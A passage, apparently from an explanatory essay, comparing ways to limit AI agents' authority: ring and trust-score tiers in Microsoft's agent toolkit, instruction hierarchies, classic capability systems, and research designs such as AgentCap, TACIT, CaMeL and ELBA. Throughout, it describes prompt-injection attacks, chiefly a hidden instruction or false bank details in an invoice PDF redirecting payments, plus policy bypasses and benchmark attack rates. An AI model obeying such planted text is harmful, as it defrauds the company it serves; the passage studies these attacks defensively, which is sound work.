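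A second gap is that the ring check doesn't distinguish confidential data from public data by default. Microsoft's scheme sets the required ring by the kind of action, and every read-only action requires only Ring 3. Multics handled this better because each segment had its own read bracket, so an administrator could make payroll data readable only from the inner rings. The tutorial shows how to override the ring for a named action, so a company could move "read payroll" to Ring 1 by hand. But it would have to do this for every sensitive source, and any source it forgot would stay at Ring 3, the lowest requirement.

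The score thresholds are also hard to reconcile:

| Where the threshold appears | Ring 0 | Ring 1 | Ring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, assigning a ring | Never | Above 0.95, with consensus | Above 0.60 |
| Specification, enforcing a ring | Never | 0.70 | Not given |
| Specification, temporary elevation | Never | 0.85, with attestation | 0.50 |
| mosiddi's post | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A lower threshold for elevation makes sense because elevation is brief and a sponsor has to vouch for the agent. The enforcement figure of 0.70 is harder to explain, because the specification lists it as the threshold for Ring 1 access but never uses it in the steps of the access check. A programmer who did use it would give Ring 1 access to agents that the assignment rule puts in Ring 2.

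mosiddi published the last row in April, on the 1,000-point scale, and noted that users can change the thresholds. Under that scheme, an agent with 920 points is in Ring 0, with full access to the system and the power to modify policies. Under the specification the same agent is in Ring 2. An administrator who configured the toolkit from the blog post would give a well-behaved agent exactly the power that the specification forbids to all agents, including the power to rewrite its own limits.

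Even with consistent thresholds, a score would reflect only past behavior. Suppose the invoice agent has handled bills correctly for six months and has a score of 0.97. When a PDF with a hidden instruction arrives, the score is unchanged, so the toolkit gives the agent the same privileges it had the day before. If the agent follows the instruction, the payment goes through without breaking a policy, and the toolkit records another successful task. The score falls only if some other part of the system detects the problem.

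*AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, the internet standards body, compares agent trust scores to credit ratings. A borrower's income and debts usually change slowly, so last year's payments are some guide to next month's. But an agent's conduct depends on the text it has just read, and an attacker can choose that text, so a good record is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a message written to defeat it.

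Microsoft's software for the Rust programming language, *agentmesh 3.4.0*, defines the rings differently again. A program assigns an agent to a ring directly, without a score. Ring 0, "Admin", allows every action, and an operator can assign an agent to it. Ring 3, "Sandboxed", refuses every action, even reading, which the specification permits in Ring 3. The operator writes a separate list of allowed actions for Ring 1 and Ring 2. The documentation doesn't require Ring 1's list to include everything on Ring 2's, so an operator could allow actions in Ring 2 that Ring 1 refuses. A company that runs some agents in Python and others in Rust can't assume that "Ring 2" means the same thing for both.

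These tiers also have no processor enforcing them. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, the toolkit enforces its rules in Python middleware, a layer of code between the agent and its tools, and the project's documentation recommends separate containers for operating-system-level isolation. This matters most for agents that can run code, because they may reach the bank or the ledger without going through the middleware.

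### The case for tiers

Tiers still have advantages, and the first is that they need little configuration. A company with 50 agents and 200 actions would need 10,000 cells for a full access matrix. With tiers it needs one level for each agent and one for each action, 250 in all, and the toolkit works out most of them by rule. People grant too much authority partly because precise grants are tedious, so a coarse scheme that a company maintains may protect it better than a precise one it abandons.

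The default is also sensible. Unassessed agents go into Ring 3, where they can't access the network, write files or start other programs. If the company installs a new agent to sort incoming mail, a hostile message can't make it pay anyone through the toolkit. The tier fully protects the company against this attack if every route to the bank goes through the check. Tiers work well for agents whose jobs never require dangerous actions, but much less well for agents like the one that pays the bills.

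The rest of the toolkit is less restrictive. According to the threat model, the policy engine allows every action if nobody loads a policy, and a tool registered under an unexpected name can bypass rules that refer to tools by name. Microsoft credits an outside security firm, Periculo, with finding these weaknesses, and advises companies to turn on a strict mode that blocks anything it doesn't recognize.

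Auditing is easy as well. To find out which agents can do irreversible damage, an auditor lists the agents in Ring 1. With individual permissions, the auditor has to collect every grant and work out what each one allows. Rings also make alarms easier to rank. The tutorial describes a detector that issues a warning when an agent attempts something one ring above its own, and a more serious alert when the gap is two or three rings. A mail-sorting agent in Ring 3 that tries to make a payment would set off the more serious alert.

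Finally, the check is simple and fast. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough for people to analyse completely. Comparing two numbers meets that standard, although the code that computes the score is more complicated. Microsoft measured 0.3 microseconds to compute a ring and 268 microseconds for its whole sequence of governance steps. Both times are negligible compared with the time a language model takes to produce a request.

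Microsoft also gives each agent a list of allowed tools, which it calls a "capability guard", to limit what the agent can do within its tier. A guard could let the invoice agent use the payment tool but not the software release tool. This would remove much of the excess authority that comes with Ring 1, but the payment tool would still accept any account number.

*The Agentic Trust Framework*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, describes a similar scheme in which agents progress through increasing levels of autonomy, with criteria and controls at each stage.

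### Ranking instructions inside the model

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao, Leike and colleagues (2024), all then at OpenAI, proposed a different kind of ranking for the text a model reads. The developer's system message comes first, the user's messages next, and text returned by tools, such as web pages, last. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

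The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this order by example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to satisfy all of them. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The model became much better at resisting attacks, including kinds it had not seen in training.

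OpenAI later wrote the ranking into its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the versions from late 2025, rules that only OpenAI could set came first, followed by system, developer and user instructions, with adjustable defaults last. Tool outputs had no authority of their own, so the model was supposed to treat an instruction on a web page as information about the page.

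For the invoice agent, the system message might allow payments only to accounts in the ledger, and the clerk might ask the agent to pay today's bills. An instruction in a PDF to pay another account ranks below both the system message and the clerk's request, so a model that has learned the hierarchy well should ignore it.

This resembles the rings of Multics, but the enforcement is different. The Multics processor blocked every attempt by a ring 4 program to write to a segment reserved for ring 1. A language model learns to follow the ranking in training. The labels that mark a message as "system" or "tool" are part of the model's input, along with the hostile text, and nothing outside the model enforces the ranking. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li, Mu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on harmless conflicts, such as different formatting instructions in the system and user messages. The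 models often failed to follow the higher-ranked message, and their bias toward certain kinds of instruction could outweigh the ranking. Newer models have replaced those six, and better training can make such failures rarer, but it can't rule them out.

An attacker can also avoid the conflict by planting false information instead of an instruction. For example, a PDF might state that the supplier has changed banks and give a new account number. The model may believe this even if it follows the hierarchy and treats the text only as information. The agent could then update the ledger and pay the new account while following every instruction from the developer and the clerk. To prevent this, the ledger program has to reject account changes that the clerk hasn't confirmed with the supplier through another channel.

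## How capabilities work

A capability system gives each program its own list of references, and the program can act only on the things they refer to. It has no levels, unlike rings and tiers, which give a program every right that belongs to its level. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the idea in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), which describes a supervisor for a computer that many people would share.

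Dennis and Van Horn called the list a C-list. Each entry is a capability, which contains a pointer to an object and the operations the program may perform on it. An entry for a segment might permit reading but not writing. The supervisor stores the list, and the program refers to an entry by its position. To write to the object in the third entry, the program requests a write to number 3. If that entry doesn't exist or permits only reading, the supervisor suspends the program.

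By using the number 3, a program therefore both identifies the object and invokes the right to use it. A program cannot even refer to an object that is missing from its list.

Part of the motivation for Dennis and Van Horn's design was to let programmers debug faulty code without endangering their own files. A parent program can create what they called an inferior sphere, which starts with an empty C-list, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's 1984 book on capability machines. The parent then copies in the capabilities the new program needs. It can reduce the rights it passes on, for instance by making a read-write segment read-only for the new program, but it can't pass on a right it doesn't hold.

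Two programs' C-lists can overlap, nest or have nothing in common. Capabilities can therefore protect the compiler and the confidential database from each other, which rings could not do within one process. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, a programmer can publish a procedure through an "entry" capability, which lets others call it only at approved points, much like a Multics gate. The procedure runs with its creator's C-list plus one capability that the caller chooses to pass. That capability is the procedure's only access to anything of the caller's, and the caller can't access the procedure's data. Giving each step of the invoice job its own C-list would remove the excess authority that rings leave.

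### Names and open files

File descriptors in ordinary operating systems are close to capabilities. A file descriptor is a position in a table that the kernel keeps for each process. The Unix command `cp` looks up file names itself, but when the shell opens the files for `cat`, it passes `cat` two file descriptors.

A Unix file descriptor is almost an entry in a capability list (C-list). One difference, according to Miller and colleagues, is that processes send descriptors to each other through sockets, and an access list controls who may use a socket. Today's systems let a process either open a file by name or receive a descriptor that is already open. Miller and Shapiro find it ironic that these systems describe only opening by name as their access control. In their view, a capability system differs from Unix mostly by not letting processes open files by name.

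The company could make the invoice agent's payment tool work like `cat` instead of `cp` by having the ledger program look up the supplier and give the agent a reference that can only be used to pay that supplier. The agent would then have no tool that accepts an account number from a PDF.

### How a program can acquire a reference

Miller, in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis from 2006, sets out the rules for a version of this design called the object-capability model. Programs and the resources they use are all objects, and an object can affect another only by sending it a message along a reference. There are four ways to come to hold a reference:

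| Way | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | The reference exists when the system starts | The payment program starts with a connection to the bank |
| Creation (Miller's "parenthood") | Whoever creates an object gets the only reference to it | The invoice agent creates a list of payments, which nobody else can reach yet |
| Endowment | A creator can give a new object references that the creator already holds | The clerk starts the invoice agent with a reference to the mailbox |
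| Introduction | An object that holds references to two others can send one of them to the other | The invoice agent sends the formatting agent a reference to the list |

For the introduction in the last row, the invoice agent must hold references to both the formatting agent and the list, and it must decide to share the list. Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references connects two groups of objects, neither group can do anything to create one. If a single object connects them, how the groups can interact depends on what that object passes between them.

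The rules hold only if there is no other way to get a reference. A program must not be able to make one out of a number, look inside another object's private memory, or communicate through variables that every object can change. C++ doesn't meet these conditions because it lets programs convert an integer into a pointer. Java prevents that, but it lets objects communicate through static variables. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, fixes this by allowing static variables to hold only data that can never change.

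### Attenuation with a wrapper

Attenuation means passing on a permission in a narrower form. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, the supervisor can do this for segments because it has built-in definitions of reading and writing them. It has no definition of "read" for a supplier ledger that somebody else programmed. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) describes the same limit in EROS, Shapiro's capability-based operating system, whose kernel can't determine whether a user-programmed object is read-only.

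Programmers can narrow such objects themselves by writing a wrapper. In JavaScript, a read-only wrapper for the ledger could be this short:

```
function readOnly(ledger) {
  return {
    read(supplier) { return ledger.read(supplier); }
  };
}
```

The clerk holds the full ledger, calls `readOnly(ledger)` and gives the resulting wrapper to the invoice agent's tool. The wrapper has one operation, `read`, which forwards the request to the ledger. The variable `ledger` stays hidden inside the function, so the tool can't reach the original. The tool can't change a record because the wrapper has no operation for it, not because a permission check refuses the request. Other wrappers could cap the size of a payment, or stop forwarding requests when the clerk turns them off, which is how capabilities are usually revoked.

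This wrapper is safe only if what it returns is safe. If `ledger.read` returns a live record with its own `change` operation, the tool can use a supplier's record to alter the account number. Shapiro describes the general problem as a read-only object that contains a read-write capability. EROS has a "weak" right to prevent this. Anything a program fetches through a weak capability is itself read-only and weak. In a programming language, a wrapper called a membrane does a similar job by automatically wrapping every object that passes through it. For the ledger, returning a plain-text copy of the record would be enough.

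Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, turned this condition into a theorem and checked the proof by computer. Their example is a one-line wrapper that returns the current contents of a memory cell. They call a value "low" if no code can use it to extract a direct reference to private data. They proved that if reading the cell always gives a low value, the wrapper is also low. A programmer can then give the wrapper to any untrusted code, which can call it any number of times without breaking the owner's rules about the cell. The theorem is about a small model language, so a real system gets the guarantee only to the extent that its language behaves like the model.

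Wrappers also affect how much an analyst can prove. Let *EA* be the authority a program will eventually have. Nobody can calculate *EA* in general, because it depends on what every program will do. Miller therefore uses two larger sets:

*EA* ⊆ *BA* ⊆ *TA*.

*TA* is the bound an analyst gets from the graph of references alone, assuming that every object might pass on everything it holds. *BA* also considers the code of objects that the analyst has examined. In the ledger example, the tool has a reference to the wrapper and the wrapper has one to the ledger, so *TA* includes the possibility that the tool will eventually change records. Anyone who reads the wrapper's code can rule this out if the records it returns are safe. Both bounds are conservative, but an analyst who uses only *TA* will reject many harmless designs.

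### Three ways to prevent forgery

The oldest method of protecting capabilities is to keep them where programs can't write. MIT's PDP-1 time-sharing system, the first to include Dennis and Van Horn's operations, stored each capability list (C-list) in memory that only the operating system could change. The Chicago Magic Number Machine, which a university group began in 1967 and never finished, had separate registers and segments for capabilities and for data. Programs could copy capabilities but not do arithmetic on them. Later systems such as seL4 and Capsicum also rely on the kernel for this protection, while CHERI builds it into the processor.

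A second method uses the programming language. Morris, in *Protection in Programming Languages* (1973), observed that procedures become a flexible protection mechanism if their users can learn about them only by running them. The read-only wrapper depends on this restriction. It would not protect against hostile Python code in the same process, because Python lets a program inspect a function's hidden variables.

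The third method works between machines and relies on secrets. Miller describes a protocol in which the machine that hosts an object gives it a long random number, called a Swiss number after the popular idea of Swiss bank accounts. Anyone who knows the number can use the object. Suppose a program on machine A wants to give a program on machine B access to an object on machine C:

1. A sends B the object's Swiss number, some hints about where to find C on the network, and a fingerprint of C's public key.
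2. B contacts a machine that appears to be C. It checks the machine's public key against the fingerprint and makes the machine prove that it knows the matching private key.
3. The two machines set up an encrypted connection, and only then does B reveal the Swiss number.

The fingerprint prevents an impostor from collecting the number, and the number is too large to guess. An attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding a 128-bit number. Signed certificates are another cryptographic form of capability.

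| Method | What prevents forgery | Works between machines | What an attacker gains by copying the bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel table | Programs can't write to the table | Not by itself | Nothing |
| Safe language | The language can't turn data into a reference | Not by itself | Nothing |
| Secret number | The number is too hard to guess | Yes | The right to use the object |

The last column came up in *Comparing capability systems*, a mailing-list discussion that Karp began in March 2026 on behalf of a group writing a standard for delegation between AI agents. Shapiro argued that Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, may have ended the use of secret numbers in ordinary memory as capabilities, because an attacker can read them without the holder's help. In KeyKOS, an earlier capability system, an attacker could also read a capability's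 bits, but no operation would turn those bits back into a capability. Gernot Heiser replied that processors can prevent Spectre by separating or resetting their internal state when they switch between programs.

Karp's group can't rely only on the safer methods, because its agents will run on different organizations' machines. Agents are also vulnerable to a much simpler attack than Spectre. If a secret number appears in the model's text, a hidden instruction may get the model to repeat it in an e-mail.

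### Whether access lists and capabilities are equivalent

Capabilities and access lists are often taught as two ways of storing the same access matrix. An access list stores a column of the matrix with its object. For example, the bank account's list shows that the clerk and the invoice agent may pay from the account. A C-list stores a row with its subject, so the invoice agent's list shows that the agent may read the mailbox, read the ledger and pay from the bank account. Either set of lists can be used to rebuild the whole matrix, so the two systems seem equivalent.

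Miller and colleagues reply that this compares the two kinds of list only at a single moment. The references in the lists point in opposite directions, which affects how programs can use and change them. An access list refers to subjects, so a program needs a separate way to name the object it wants, such as a file name. A capability refers to the object, so it can also serve as the name.

The direction also affects who can be a subject. Somebody has to keep the names in an access list up to date, which is hard if new subjects appear every second. Designers therefore tend to use a few stable subjects, such as user accounts, so every program a user runs has the same rights. If the invoice agent starts a helper to read one bill, an access-list system usually runs the helper under the agent's account. In a capability system, the agent gives the helper a new C-list with one entry, and no administrator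 has to register the helper.

Miller and colleagues argue that people also confuse several designs called "capabilities". They describe three that differ from access lists. In "capabilities as rows", a subject has a list of rights but doesn't choose which one to use for a request. In "capabilities as keys", the subject must choose a key, but the key is separate from the door and anyone can give a copy to anyone. The third is the object-capability model.

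| Property | Access lists | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Naming a resource always conveys the right to use it | Impossible | Possible | No | Yes |
| B. Subjects can create new subjects | Not in practice | In practice | Yes | Yes |
| C. Each subject manages its own rights | Not in practice | In practice | Yes | Yes |
| D. Subjects choose which right to use | No | No | Yes | Yes |
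| E. Resources can also be subjects | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| F. Passing on a right requires access to the recipient | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |

A seventh property, G, is that programs can create new resources to protect. All four models have it. The Unix feature misleadingly named "POSIX capabilities" does not, because it is a fixed set of flags for broad powers, such as changing the owner of any file on the system.

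The table shows that access lists and capabilities aren't strictly equivalent, but only property A is impossible for access lists. Properties B and C describe the systems that Miller and colleagues knew in 2003, and a designer could build an access-list system that registered a new subject for every task. Lampson had suggested something similar when he allowed individual processes to be subjects. Miller writes in his thesis that readers often wrongly credit Lampson with the equivalence argument, though Lampson's paper describes several differences between the two systems.

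Property A matters most for the invoice agent. An access list can allow the agent to use the bank account, but the payee's name arrives separately, perhaps in a PDF from a stranger. This would still be true if each task had its own entry in the list.

### Whether a capability system can stop rights from leaking

The second dispute is about confinement, which means preventing a program from passing on rights or information. In 1984 Boebert argued that capabilities alone could not enforce a basic military rule, under which a program with access to secrets must not write to less secret files. As Miller and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument involves a low-clearance program, a high-clearance program and a memory segment called Low that both may read:

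1. The low program has a capability to write to Low. It stores a copy of that capability in Low itself.
2. The high program reads Low, as the rules allow, and picks up the capability.
3. The high program uses it to copy secrets into Low, where the low program can read them.

Karger wrote in 1988 of a "fundamental inability" to solve confinement. In a paper on Java security, Wallach and colleagues warned that any two programs that could exchange references could share rights without the system's involvement.

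Boebert's attack works only on a system that treats capabilities like any other data. Miller and colleagues point out that most capability systems keep the two separate, so they can let the high program read data from Low without letting it read capabilities from Low, which makes step 2 fail. Kain and Landwehr (1987) state in *On Access Checking in Capability-Based Systems* that a system can't enforce the military rule if it passes capabilities by the same rules as it copies data. Shapiro and Weber later proved that confinement is possible when a system controls the two kinds of transfer separately.

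The reply to Wallach and colleagues is property F, under which a program can send a right only to a program it can already reach. An administrator can therefore protect a right by leaving no path from its holders to the untrusted program. This takes care, because one forgotten reference may create a path.

Boebert was correct about systems where capabilities are secret numbers. Any channel that carries text can carry the number, and the system may not detect it. Miller and colleagues accept this, though they cite designs with added defences. This exception is a problem for AI agents because they communicate mostly in text. To get the stronger guarantee, a developer has to keep the secret in software outside the model and let the model refer to it by a label that is useless elsewhere.

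Confinement can also apply to a program from a stranger. Miller and Shapiro compare it to buying a calculator in a box. The buyer may not trust the manufacturer, but can see that no wires come out of the box, so the calculator can't send the buyer's figures to anyone. In software, the manufacturer supplies only code, and the customer chooses which references it starts with. EROS automated the check with a program called a constructor, which examined a new program's initial capabilities for any that could leak information.

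This argument rests on three assumptions. It covers only overt channels, so a confined program might still signal to an accomplice by varying how long it takes to answer. The underlying system must enforce its rules correctly. According to Shapiro's slides, the EROS confinement mechanism was verified but its implementation was not. And the customer must start the program. Miller and Shapiro exclude a calculation service on the manufacturer's website because the customer can't tell what else it is connected to. The same applies to a language model on another company's servers. The invoice company can confine the tools that act on the model's requests, but it can't use this method to control what happens to the invoices it sends to the model.

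### Practical objections

Karger and Herbert raised the problem of auditing in 1984. If someone has tampered with the ledger, a security officer will want to know who had access to it. The officer can read this from the ledger's access list, but in a capability system has to search every C-list. If the capabilities are secret numbers, copies may be in places that nobody can search.

Karger and Herbert proposed giving the officer a list of every subject with permission to use the object. Miller and Shapiro reply that this list would leave out anyone who reaches the ledger through a wrapper, which is how careful programmers share access. The officer could trace references backward from the ledger through the wrappers, but would then find many programs that could never have changed a record. Access lists also don't show who can influence a program on the list. Still, they give the officer a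 quick first answer, and capability systems need extra record-keeping to do the same.

Users also have the burden of managing many references. People can't remember positions in a C-list, so Dennis and Van Horn added directories that match readable names to capabilities, and a user's main directory became available at login. Sharing a reference with the right permissions is harder. Karp recalls a document editor with tabs for editing, reading and appending, in which the "Share" button passed on whatever rights the current tab had. Users kept sharing documents from the editing tab and giving away more rights than they intended, so the designers had to add a menu and another click.

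Wrappers also take time to run and can fail. Karger suggested storing the result of following a chain of wrappers so that the processor needn't repeat the work, and KeyKOS and EROS both did this. Karp sees a further difficulty with agents, which plan as they go, so nobody knows in advance which wrappers they will need. He suggests that an agent might write its own. But access must be narrowed before the agent gets the reference, since an agent that already has full access to the ledger can ignore its own read-only wrapper.

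Gutmann (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, objected more broadly that users ask for results, such as keeping pay details from everyone except payroll staff and the employee concerned, rather than for either system. He thought access lists expressed most such requests better, and that Unix and Windows used them because they were practical. In a later message he compared the paper by Miller and colleagues to a hypothetical "Monorail Myths Demolished", arguing that an author can demolish any myth by picking examples carefully and offering theoretical solutions. KeyKOS and EROS were working systems, so the solutions were not purely theoretical. But his criticism of the examples was fair, because none of the seven properties is the ability to list everyone who can use a resource, which is the main strength of access lists.

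Meijer (2015) replied that Unix's designers chose its model for time-sharing, when people could trust the software but not the other users, and that the situation is now mostly the reverse. Leichter (2015) doubted this history and thought access lists won because they were a simple extension of the information systems already stored with each file. Frantz (2015) pointed to older systems, including Multics, whose security model assumed that users had written the code they ran and so trusted it.

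The invoice agent fits Meijer's description of the present, in which the company trusts the clerk but can't fully trust the software acting for the clerk. An access list that names only the clerk doesn't distinguish between them. Gutmann's payroll rule is about people, so a list of people is the natural way to write it. A company can use both lists and capabilities. It can keep a list of which employees may see pay details and have a program check that list before issuing a capability for one record to one agent.

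## Capability systems built for AI agents

Several research groups have built software that issues capabilities to AI agents. In each design, the model proposes an action and ordinary code allows or blocks it. Depending on the design, the capability is a signed token that a program checks before a tool runs, a value in a program that the agent writes, or a short-lived permission that software assembles for a single operation.

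### Tokens checked before each tool call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system with two checkpoints between the model and its tools. A policy engine decides whether to issue a token for each call the model proposes, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool. The design assumes that an attacker can control the documents and messages the model reads, and through them the calls it proposes, but can't forge signatures or reach a tool by another route.

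Someone first has to write a policy with a grant for each kind of action. The paper's sample grant for sending money permits one call within 30 seconds, and only by an agent that already holds a token for checking the balance. When the model proposes a payment, it must also declare a purpose, such as paying a bill. The policy engine then checks seven conditions in order:

1. The agent is not in the sandbox, where AgentCap puts agents after repeated misconduct.
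2. The tool matches a grant in the policy.
3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, come from an acceptable source.
4. The grant lists the declared purpose.
5. The agent's trust score meets the grant's threshold.
6. The agent already holds a valid token for every prerequisite, in the same session.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a channel to the outside world.

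If any condition fails, the engine denies the request and logs the reason. Otherwise it signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose. The token also records when it expires, how many calls it permits, which prerequisites and forbidden combinations applied, the agent's trust score at the time, and the log entry that explains the decision. The gateway verifies the signature and confirms that the token is still in force, has calls left, belongs to the agent presenting it, and matches the action and resource of the call.

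The declared purpose offers little protection against fraud because the model supplies it. A model that has followed an instruction hidden in a PDF can still declare its purpose as "pay a bill." Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept this limit and use the declared purpose only to stop an agent from getting a token for one purpose and using it for another.

The token also has no field for the call's arguments. A payment token names the company's bank transfers but not the supplier, so the token itself does not restrict who can be paid. The policy engine checks the recipient before it issues the token, and the software around the model must then send the gateway the same call that the engine approved.

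AgentCap is partly a tier system, because each refused request lowers an agent's trust score and the agent loses permissions as the score drops. Agents start at 0.8, the score that the sample payment grant requires. A hidden line that provokes a single refused request could therefore stop the invoice agent from paying anyone until its score recovers. Unlike in Microsoft's rings, a high score grants nothing by itself, so even an agent with a perfect score needs a grant for each action.

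Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, and 949 versions of them with hostile instructions planted in the data. InjecAgent supplied another 1,054 attacks. The attack success rate counts attacks that the agent carried out, not attempts that AgentCap blocked.

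| Benchmark and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, no defence | User tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

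Without any attack, AgentCap lowered the share of tasks completed by between 2.0 and 7.2 percentage points.

GPT-5.4's zeros partly reflect the model, so they don't show that the policies had no gaps. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o, which ran behind the same kind of boundary, used an argument that the policy left unprotected or a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Others asked only for a misleading text reply, which no check on tools can prevent. Each result also comes from a single run, so the figures don't show how much they would vary between runs.

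*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each call against a list of rules that a language model writes for the task, and uses no tokens. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on the same 949 AgentDojo attacks with GPT-4o. Its attack success rate was about the same as AgentCap's, but its agent completed fewer tasks, both under attack (59.6%, compared with 74.9% for AgentCap) and without attacks (68.0%, compared with 78.4%). Progent's rules often blocked legitimate calls because the calls' arguments differed from the values the model had predicted.

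This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the enforcement method from the effect of policy quality. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand after reading the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks. They fixed the policies before the tests and included no rules against particular attack texts, so the attacks were tested fairly. But they knew the user tasks in advance, whereas a company rarely has a list of everything its staff will ask an agent to do.

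### Capabilities in the agent's own code

When an agent makes tool calls one at a time, the surrounding software can check only one call at a time. If the agent writes a short program instead, a compiler can check the whole program before any of it runs.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses this approach and has the agent write code in the programming language Scala 3. A capability is an ordinary value in the program, such as an open file. The compiler tracks which capabilities each piece of code uses and records them in the code's type. A function that uses none is pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't write a file or contact a server.

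Confidential files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent can process their contents only with pure functions. Suppose `report` is a file that the agent may write to:

```scala
val payslip = readClassified("payslip.txt")

payslip.map(text => text.toUpperCase)              // accepted
payslip.map(text => { report.write(text); text })  // rejected
```

The compiler rejects the last line because the function uses `report`. It does so whether the model wrote that line because of a hidden instruction or by mistake. Agents must also use a "safe mode" that forbids features such as unchecked type casts, which could prevent the compiler from tracking a capability.

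If the agent needs a summary of the payslip, it can send the text to a second model that the company trusts and may run on its own machines. The summary is also classified, so when the agent prints it, the user sees the real text but the agent's main model receives only a placeholder. TACIT can therefore keep a confidential document such as an invoice from reaching a model on another company's servers.

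Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a directory of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted attacks and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets, for a total of 131 trials per model. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With it, neither model's output contained a secret, and the models still completed 99.2% and 90.0% of tasks respectively. When the researchers ran TACIT on AgentDojo, it blocked all but one of the attacks.

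Writing Scala did little harm to the agents' performance. On τ²-bench, a customer service simulation, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real software repairs, the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. The greater burden is on the company, which needs typed versions of its tools. These took a few hundred lines for each customer service domain, on top of a shared library of about 1,000 lines.

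The guarantee doesn't stop a program from signaling a secret by how long it takes to run. The compiler also can't check what outside programs do, so if the agent is allowed to start them, Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a separate sandbox.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is an earlier design that also has the agent write a program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work between two models, following a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023:

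1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It never sees untrusted text.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts specific values, such as an e-mail address. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the plan. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies, also written in Python, that examine the call, its arguments and their tags.

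For the invoice agent, the plan might be to extract the supplier and amount from each new bill, look up the supplier's account and pay. A hidden line in a PDF can't add a step because the planning model never reads the PDF. The hidden line can still change the extracted amount, so CaMeL needs the tags and policies as well as the two separate models.

The tags that CaMeL calls capabilities describe data but grant no right to use anything. They are closer to the ring numbers that Multics stored with addresses. CaMeL doesn't need to trace influence through a language model, because it treats all of the second model's output as untrusted and keeps it away from the planner.

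Later work has tried to make CaMeL's checks stronger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python lets a variable change type and a program inspect itself, which makes it hard to prove anything about a plan in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that CaMeL applies its policies only when a call is about to run, so it may catch a violation after most of the work is done. CaMeL also has no natural way to express a rule about the whole plan, such as "close every ticket you open".

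CaMeLoT converts the planning model's plan into a diagram of every path the plan could take. A program called a model checker then searches the diagram for a path that breaks a logical rule, such as a rule that the agent never pays before checking the ledger. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planning model, which revises the plan before any tool runs. CaMeLoT assumes that loops may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

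A fixed plan also stops an agent from reacting to what it reads. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) removes this limit with ELBA, a system that uses Haskell. An ELBA agent can read a document and then write more code, which must follow the same type rules. To open a file, the agent needs a `Path` value for a directory it may use. It can narrow that value to one file in the directory, but the compiler rejects a file name written as ordinary text, so knowing a file's name isn't enough to open it.

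Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. ELBA completed roughly twice as many as CaMeL when both systems enforced their policies, and about 15% more when neither did. All four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all 105 standard attacks in both systems, even without policies. GPT-5.4 did much worse without a defence in the AgentCap tests, but there its reasoning was turned off and it ran in an ordinary agent that read untrusted text directly.

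To make the test harder, Zhou and colleagues changed the software so that whenever a subordinate agent encountered an attack, it received the attacker's instructions as its task. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, while none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with them. But the policies also blocked legitimate actions, so the number of user tasks completed under attack fell by 33% to 44%.

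### Permissions assembled from the task

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, describe a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report an issue in a named code repository. Hidden text in one PDF names an attacker's repository instead. A list of allowed tools wouldn't stop the agent from filing the issue there, because the task requires the issue tool. The mistake is letting a PDF supply the destination. This can also happen without an attacker, if the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

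Their system, IntentCap, builds each permission from four sources and lets each source fill only certain fields:

| Source | What it may supply | In the PDF task |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, chosen objects, destinations, approvals | The two files and the repository |
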